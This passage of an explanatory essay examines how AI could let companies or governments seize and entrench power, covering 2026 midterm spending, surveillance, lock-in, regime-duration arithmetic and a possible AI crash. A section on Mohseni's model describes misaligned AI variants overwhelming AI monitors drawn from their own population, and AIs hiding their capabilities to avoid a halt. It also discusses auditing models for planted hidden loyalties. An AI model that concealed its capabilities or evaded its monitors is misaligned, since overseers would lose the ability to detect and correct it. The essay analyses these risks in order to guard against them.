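Taking control also requires physical means, such as chips, electricity, factories and weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so their leaders would need data centre owners to keep the computers running. On a Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rivals might fight back with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites, and Parrack expects the United States to develop the means to dominate space but hold back from using them. Even a near-monopoly on an important technology may therefore not be enough to take control.

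This objection is much weaker if a state has already automated its army, because whoever controls the software then controls the weapons. It also applies less to the methods Hadshar mainly has in mind, such as turning public opinion against opponents and making deals with other powerful groups. All three objections apply most strongly to a company leader acting alone. A head of government already has police, soldiers and legal authority, which is a good reason to assign more of the risk to heads of government, as nonplus does.

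### Evidence that would change the estimate

Hadshar said in the interview that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI stayed at its present level permanently. She would still expect moderate concentration, within the historical range. A long stall in progress would therefore lower the overall risk, mainly by making superintelligence this century less likely. It would not necessarily change the 23 per cent figure, which is conditional on superintelligence arriving.

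For the company routes, the gap between a company's best internal model and its rivals' best model is more informative than the gap between public models. The first probability in the chain should rise if that gap widens as AI takes over more of the research, and fall if rivals stay close through a period of rapid automation. The number of people who can inspect or block a change to a model's training matters too. If 500 employees could do so last year and only five can now, the company has removed a check, even if nobody has taken advantage of its absence.

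Auditing tests would help judge the risk from hidden loyalties. One team could plant harmless loyalties in 20 models and ask another team to find them. Finding 19 would be encouraging for models of that kind, but much less so for a model far more capable than the auditors' tools. A public authority able to test models properly and stop a training run would reduce the risk from companies, but it could increase the risk from heads of government if it answered only to the president.

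For armed forces, the most useful evidence is who can change the orders that military AI will obey. If one office can do so alone, the estimated risk of a takeover should rise, even if that office has never misused its position. The estimate should fall if the defence ministry, the legislature and a court must each approve the change separately, provided that people in each still read what they are approving.

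## Testing whether a shift in power could become permanent

A group that takes control of a country, or a company that dominates a market, may lose its position within a few years. Entrenchment is the process by which those who have gained power make the gain hard to reverse. Lock-in is the extreme case, in which an arrangement lasts indefinitely because it can no longer be changed.

### Persistent, self-reinforcing and irreversible advantages

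Suppose company A has 200 data centres and company B has 100. If both grow by 30 per cent a year, A keeps its two-to-one advantage. If A's size gets it cheaper chips, which let it grow faster than B, its advantage increases as it grows. If A owns the only factory that makes the chips and refuses to sell to B, B can't catch up, but a government could still break A up. The advantage is irreversible only when governments, customers and A's own staff have all lost the means to end it.

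A steady ratio over several years suggests that the advantage persists but doesn't reinforce itself. A setback helps to test this. If a fire destroys 50 of A's data centres, the ratio falls to 1.5. It will stay there if both companies grow at the same rate, but it will rise again if being larger makes a company grow faster.

An assessor can test whether an advantage could become permanent by naming the people who could undo it, listing what they would need, and asking whether they would still have those things when they acted. Suppose officials would take 18 months to notice that A had become dangerous and another two years to break it up. If A could generate its own electricity and defend its own sites within three years, the officials would finish six months too late.

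### Profits that buy more computing

Owners of computing can use their profits to buy more of it, but chips wear out or become obsolete, so owners have to keep reinvesting to maintain their advantage. If chips last five years, an owner has to replace a fifth of them each year to keep the fleet the same size. A yearly profit equal to a fifth of the chips' price covers this. If the profit is three-tenths of the price, the fleet can grow by 10 per cent a year, and if it is one-tenth, the fleet shrinks by 10 per cent. After a bad decade, a landowner still has the land, but a data-centre owner may have little more than buildings and power lines.

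West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres and other capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, 71 per cent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend about $700 billion over the year. West also cited a Morgan Stanley forecast that the big technology companies would spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash.

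If the forecast is right, profits alone can't sustain the present pace. The companies need lenders and shareholders to fund the rest, and those investors can refuse. That gives people outside the companies leverage over them, although investors are more likely to use it to demand higher returns than to protect the public.

### Political spending in the 2026 midterms

Companies can also use their profits to influence the rules that limit those profits. In American elections, much of this money goes through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with a candidate. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The four companies that West described spend about that much every hour, or $700 billion a year.

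Most of the AI money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money did not go to elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive personally gave Public First $1 million.

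The networks fought hardest over one Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future, which opposes regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. By Sledge's slightly lower count, the two networks spent $21.3 million on this race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. Bores lost, perhaps partly because of the spending against him, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

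The networks were much more cautious afterwards. A week before the general election, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in that election. The largest amount, $4.8 million, supported a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost after her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On election day, voters also rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats to win control of Congress.

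A super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its influence because, in Dahl's terms, a donation to someone who was going to win anyway has no power over the result. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examines Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose methods the AI networks copied. Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent, but White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost.

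Such a donation may still win one legislator's gratitude, and it may also frighten others. If a politician drops a bill because a super PAC might attack, the election results won't show it. This kind of influence is Lukes's second dimension of power. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) describes the spending as partly a way to send a message. White argues that this leverage depends on legislators' fear of the networks, and that the losses have greatly reduced it.

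Companies also seek political influence through lobbying and state-level groups. Tech Oversight's *653 million in campaign contributions, armies of lobbyists* (2026), from a group that campaigns against the industry, reports that in the first quarter of 2026 Meta spent $7.1 million on federal lobbying, Google's parent Alphabet $4.1 million, Anthropic $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* (2026) reports that Meta was putting another $65 million into state-level groups to oppose legislators who support AI regulation.

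The midterms are good evidence that the owners of AI cannot yet buy a contested election. But the sums were small for such rich companies, and the two networks' efforts partly offset each other. Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million of the around $100 million it started with, and its donors could easily replace what it spent.

Whether AI companies' election spending entrenches their power depends more on what it buys than on how much they spend. A House seat comes up for election every two years, so voters can soon correct a mistake. A federal law overriding state AI rules would last until Congress repealed it, and would keep all fifty states from trying different approaches. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, identifies a single national framework as one of the main aims of the spending. The Senate had earlier removed a provision overriding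 state rules from a bill.

### Surveillance and the loss of skills

A government that can watch everyone can stop opponents before they organise. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 staff and well over 100,000 informers for 16 million people. AI could do much of that work without informers, who can lie, resign or change sides.

In the past, false alarms limited mass surveillance. Suppose a system monitors 50 million people, of whom 1,000 are plotting against the government, and classifies 99 per cent of people correctly. It catches 990 plotters but also flags about 500,000 innocent people. A police force that can investigate 10,000 of these suspects a year would find about 20 plotters a year. If AI agents could investigate every suspect within a week, the false alarms would no longer protect the plotters, but innocent people would still suffer from them.

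A government can watch its opponents closely and still fail to stop them. In 1989 the East German government knew a great deal about its opponents but fell anyway, because Soviet troops stayed in their barracks and its own forces did not fire on the crowds. Surveillance would entrench a government much more firmly if machines also made the arrests. A useful test is whether people who oppose the surveillance can still meet, raise money and take the government to court.

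Skills can disappear without anyone suppressing them. Suppose a country has 1,000 radiologists, stops training new ones because AI reads scans better, and loses 3 per cent of them each year. After 20 years about 540 remain, most of them close to retirement. If the AI supplier then triples its price, the country may need more than a decade to train replacements, and soon it won't have anyone to teach them. Comparing the time needed to rebuild a skill with the notice a supplier has to give is a better way to measure this risk than counting the jobs lost.

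Organisations can be just as hard to replace. A union that loses its members to automation also loses its funds, its negotiators and its members' habit of trusting one another. Anyone who later wanted to resist the owners of AI would have to rebuild these first. A country can guard against this by keeping some people in practice, as airlines do by having pilots land without the autopilot, but it has to pay for skills that seem unnecessary at the time.

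### Institutions run by machines

Human enforcers age, defect and die, so every past regime has had to keep recruiting people who might not share its founders' aims. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI could remove this need. They assume that someone develops AI that can do the relevant work at least as well as people, and that engineers can make it pursue the intended goals.

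1. **An institution could preserve detailed values without distortion.** A constitution leaves later generations to guess what its founders wanted. A digital system could store far more, perhaps including an AI mind that could answer questions on the founders' behalf. Error correction would protect the data. If each of five copies has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an error in the same place, and errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is only about one in 100 million.
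2. **AI systems could pursue those values faithfully.** An institution could test its AI staff, compare them with the stored original and replace any that had drifted. It would not have to persuade each new generation.
3. **The institution could defend itself.** If most of the world's economic and military power stood behind it when it began, no rival would be strong enough to overthrow it. It could keep copies of itself in many places to survive natural disasters. Finnveden and colleagues think it could last for millions of years, and possibly trillions.

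The claim about preservation is the strongest, because computers already copy data almost perfectly. But exact copies also preserve mistakes, and a record of old values can't fully specify how to apply them to a situation that nobody imagined. The argument depends most on the claim about faithful AI staff. That claim requires AI to stay aligned for an extremely long time, in conditions very unlike those in which engineers tested it. Copies of one model may also share a flaw, so comparing them with each other or with the original may not reveal it.

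The claim about defence depends on how the institution gets its power. Governments that disagree about almost everything would have to create it together, or somebody would have to conquer them. Finnveden and colleagues argue that lock-in is feasible, not that it is likely. The institution could also enforce only a ban on slavery and leave everything else open, so it need not be a tyranny.

Some supporters of the idea have doubted it. Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* describes lock-in as one of the weakest parts of an essay series that relied on it. The post calls the earlier treatment "pretty hand-wavy" and notes that it rested partly on informal notes by Riedel. The 2022 paper argues for lock-in much more fully, but nobody can test the argument by experiment.

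MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider lock-in that people might choose. Rivals who do not trust one another could jointly inspect an AI system and have it enforce their agreement, even if one of them later changed its mind. That could solve Fearon's commitment problem, but if the agreement were bad, people would still be bound by it, including those born after it was made.

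MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. One reason is that nobody yet knows who will win. Suppose three companies are equally likely to win all of a prize, and each values a share of it at the square root of that share. Gambling is worth 1/3 to each company, while a guaranteed third is worth √(1/3), or about 0.58, so all three should agree to share. Once one company has a 90 per cent chance of winning, gambling is worth 0.9 to it, which is more than 0.58, so it will refuse.

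### The arithmetic of duration

If an arrangement has the same chance h of falling every year, the probability that it lasts n years is

(1 − h)ⁿ

If a shift in power has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year, the probability that it lasts a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Over long periods, small changes in the yearly chance make a large difference to this probability.

| Yearly chance of falling | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years |
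|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | Under 0.01% | Practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically never |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | Practically never |
| 0.0001% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 37% |

A regime with a 99 per cent chance of lasting a century is effectively permanent for anyone alive today, but it would almost certainly fall long before reaching the millions of years that Finnveden and colleagues discuss. Arguing that people could live under a dictatorship for life therefore requires much weaker premises than arguing that it could last for the whole future of civilisation.

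A regime's yearly chance of falling is roughly the sum of its chances of falling from each separate cause. In the next table, the figures for a regime without AI are invented and add up to 1 per cent.

| Cause of collapse | Yearly chance | Could AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| A leader's death and a fight over the succession | 0.25% | Largely, if AI systems go on following the leader's instructions |
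| Soldiers, police or officials who refuse orders | 0.25% | Yes, if obedient machines do their work |
| Popular revolt | 0.15% | Largely, through surveillance and automated force |
| Defeat by another state | 0.15% | Only if the regime stays ahead of every rival or none is left |
| Economic failure | 0.10% | Partly; better planning cannot create scarce resources or correct a foolish goal |
| Natural disaster | 0.10% | Partly; early warning and spare copies reduce the damage |

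If AI removed only the first three causes, the yearly chance of the regime ending would fall to 0.35 per cent, and its probability of lasting a century would be 70 per cent. But AI also adds a cause, because the machines might fail, be hacked or pursue goals other than the regime's. If that adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance, the probability of lasting a century falls to 58 per cent. To get the yearly chance down to 0.01 per cent, the regime would have to eliminate nearly every cause, including the one AI added.

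Rulers may also decide to change the system themselves, as Mikhail Gorbachev did in the Soviet Union. AI removes that possibility only if the rulers have bound themselves in a way they can't undo.

Waiting to see whether a regime lasts is a very slow test of its permanence. Suppose an observer thinks a new regime's chance of falling each year is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. If the regime survives ten years, the probability that it is the more durable kind rises from 50 to only 52 per cent, and if it survives a century, to 73 per cent. The observer would learn far more by checking which causes of collapse the regime has removed.

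The calculation also assumes that a year is the right unit of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could soon bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If regimes fall because the world changes around them, a regime that used to have a 1 per cent chance of falling each year might have a 10 per cent chance, and so only about a 35 per cent chance of surviving the decade. Rapid change could therefore make AI-backed regimes less stable at first, until one of them controlled the technology that caused the change.

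### Selection among AI variants

The institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe has to keep its AI staff faithful while it copies, modifies and replaces them. Mohseni models how this could fail, assuming that AI variants multiply in proportion to the resources they keep. A misaligned variant keeps everything, while an aligned one leaves a share to people, so without a penalty the misaligned variant spreads faster.

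Monitors can change that by catching misaligned variants and removing some of their resources. If they catch a misaligned variant half the time and remove four-fifths of its resources, the expected sanction is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Misaligned variants die out as long as the expected sanction is greater than the share that aligned variants give away.

But if the monitors are themselves AIs from the same population, their work gets worse as misalignment spreads among them. Let x be the share that aligned variants leave to people, S the expected sanction when misaligned variants are very rare, and z the misaligned fraction of the population. The sanction is then S(1 − z), and it equals x at the tipping point

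z = 1 − x/S

With x = 0.1 and S = 0.4, the tipping point is a misaligned share of 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. When misaligned variants make up half of the population, the sanction is 0.2. The misaligned variants decline because they keep 0.8 of their resources, while aligned variants keep 0.9. When misaligned variants make up 80 per cent, the sanction is only 0.08, so they keep 0.92, more than the aligned variants' 0.9, and take over.

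The tipping point of 75 per cent falls quickly when detection gets worse. If the initial sanction drops from 0.4 to 0.2, the tipping point is 50 per cent, and at 0.1 a single misaligned variant can start to spread. Detection could get worse if AIs hide their capability to avoid a halt, and even aligned ones may have reason to do so. The tipping point also falls if aligned variants are more generous. If they left people 30 per cent instead of 10, with the initial sanction at 0.4, misaligned variants would take over once they passed 25 per cent.

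Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor. The sanction then stays at 0.4 no matter how many variants are misaligned, and there is no tipping point. One well-aligned AI would not be enough to protect people, because AIs that care about people each benefit from what the others give, and those that give less grow faster.

The model matters less while developers choose which systems to copy. Developers impose a sanction when they retire a bad system, and customers do the same when they stop using it. But customers may choose badly, since users in Anthropic's study gave high ratings to many potentially disempowering conversations. Selection is also a problem for a dictator who relies on AIs. If AIs that serve the regime spend resources on it, variants that only pretend to serve it save those resources, which gives them the same advantage.

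### Economies of scale against diffusion

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, asks in *Balance of power* (December 2025) why large organisations have not already taken over everything. If bigger companies and states grow faster because they are big, the largest should eventually control the rest. One reason he gives is that large organisations become slow and wasteful. The other is that knowledge spreads, as employees change jobs, rivals take products apart to copy them, and poor countries learn from rich ones.

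Buterin thinks technology is weakening both protections. Automation lets an organisation grow without hiring and coordinating as many people. Products are also harder to inspect than they used to be. A rival could take apart a steam engine, but someone who uses an AI model over the internet can't see how it works or change it.

Economies of scale can widen a lead while diffusion narrows it. A's lead over B can be measured in doublings, so that twice the resources is one doubling and four times is two. Suppose economies of scale increase the lead, in doublings, by 10 per cent each year. A lead of two to one becomes six to one after ten years and more than 100 to one after twenty. If diffusion also removes a tenth of the lead each year, the lead is 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 times what it was the year before, and B slowly catches up. When the effect of scale is modest, a modest amount of diffusion is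 enough to determine whether the lead grows or shrinks.

Buterin proposes making diffusion mandatory. He points to existing measures such as the European Union's requirement that devices use a common charging port, bans on contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and software licences that oblige anyone who distributes an altered program to share its code. He suggests going further, for example by taxing products more heavily the more proprietary they are. He also wants people to be free to build tools that work with a company's platform without the company's permission.

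These measures would target the growth of the lead without requiring anyone to decide which company was too powerful. They would be less effective against an advantage in computing power, because people who download a published model don't also get its owner's chips.

Diffusion also spreads dangerous abilities. If each organisation with a certain model had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 1 per cent with ten organisations and 63 per cent with 1,000. Publishing a model is also irreversible, since nobody can recall the copies. A government that forced companies to publish everything to prevent a permanent concentration of power would therefore risk making dangerous abilities permanently available.

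Buterin proposes developing defensive technology at the same time, such as secure software and better protection against disease, to make a world with many powerful actors safer. This works where defence is cheap and people adopt it quickly, but it works badly where attackers act first, as when an open model turned published browser fixes into attacks before users had installed the fixes.

Some forms of diffusion are easier to reverse. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. A supplier that sells access can cut off a customer who tries to make a weapon, which it could not do if the customer had downloaded a copy, but it could also cut off a critic. The case for mandatory publication is therefore strongest for abilities that would do little harm whoever had them, and for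 common standards that let customers change supplier. For dangerous abilities, shared control over access is safer, as long as no single company can withdraw that access.

### What a financial crash would do

Companies are investing trillions of dollars in AI based on tens of billions in revenue, according to *After the AI Crash* (2026). If investors lose confidence, the owners of AI may look much weaker. Whether other people would gain power depends on who buys their assets.

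*What will an AI crash look like?* (Nandlall, 2026) compares the AI boom with the telecoms industry's investment in optical fibre in the late 1990s. Investors could suffer huge losses, while utilities and infrastructure funds might buy assets cheaply. *After the AI Crash* proposes that Congress turn abandoned data centres into a public cloud and continue research that companies stop funding. Either these purchases or a public cloud would disperse ownership.

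Railways are a less encouraging precedent. Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes how ownership of American railways became concentrated after a financial panic in 1873. Within about three decades, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that the dominant AI firms could absorb their rivals in the same way unless regulators act first.

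Suppose five rich companies own 70 per cent of AI computing and many indebted ones own the rest. A crash bankrupts firms that hold 20 per cent. If the rich companies buy all of that computing, their share rises to 90 per cent. If a public cloud buys it, their share stays at 70. If the rich companies have also borrowed too much and have to sell 20 per cent to utilities, their share falls to 50. The hyperscalers have other profitable businesses, which makes concentration more likely, but the forecast West cited suggests they too will need a lot of outside money.

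Old computing hardware may also be worth less to its buyers than old track or fibre, which stayed useful for decades. A three-year-old AI chip may be far behind the newest ones. Researchers and hospitals could use a public cloud built on such chips, but it would not let them compete with the leading AI companies. Data centre buildings and their grid connections would hold their value better.

Open-weight models would survive a crash intact, because creditors can't repossess files that people have already downloaded. Princeton CITP suggests that these models could become stranded assets that others build on, if regulation supports them. But new ones might become scarce, because the companies that give them away would have less money to train them.

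A regulator that starts planning only after the crash may have to either let a dominant company buy a bankrupt rival or let hospitals lose the service they rely on. Setting rules beforehand on who may buy, and setting aside public money to bid, would give the regulator another option.
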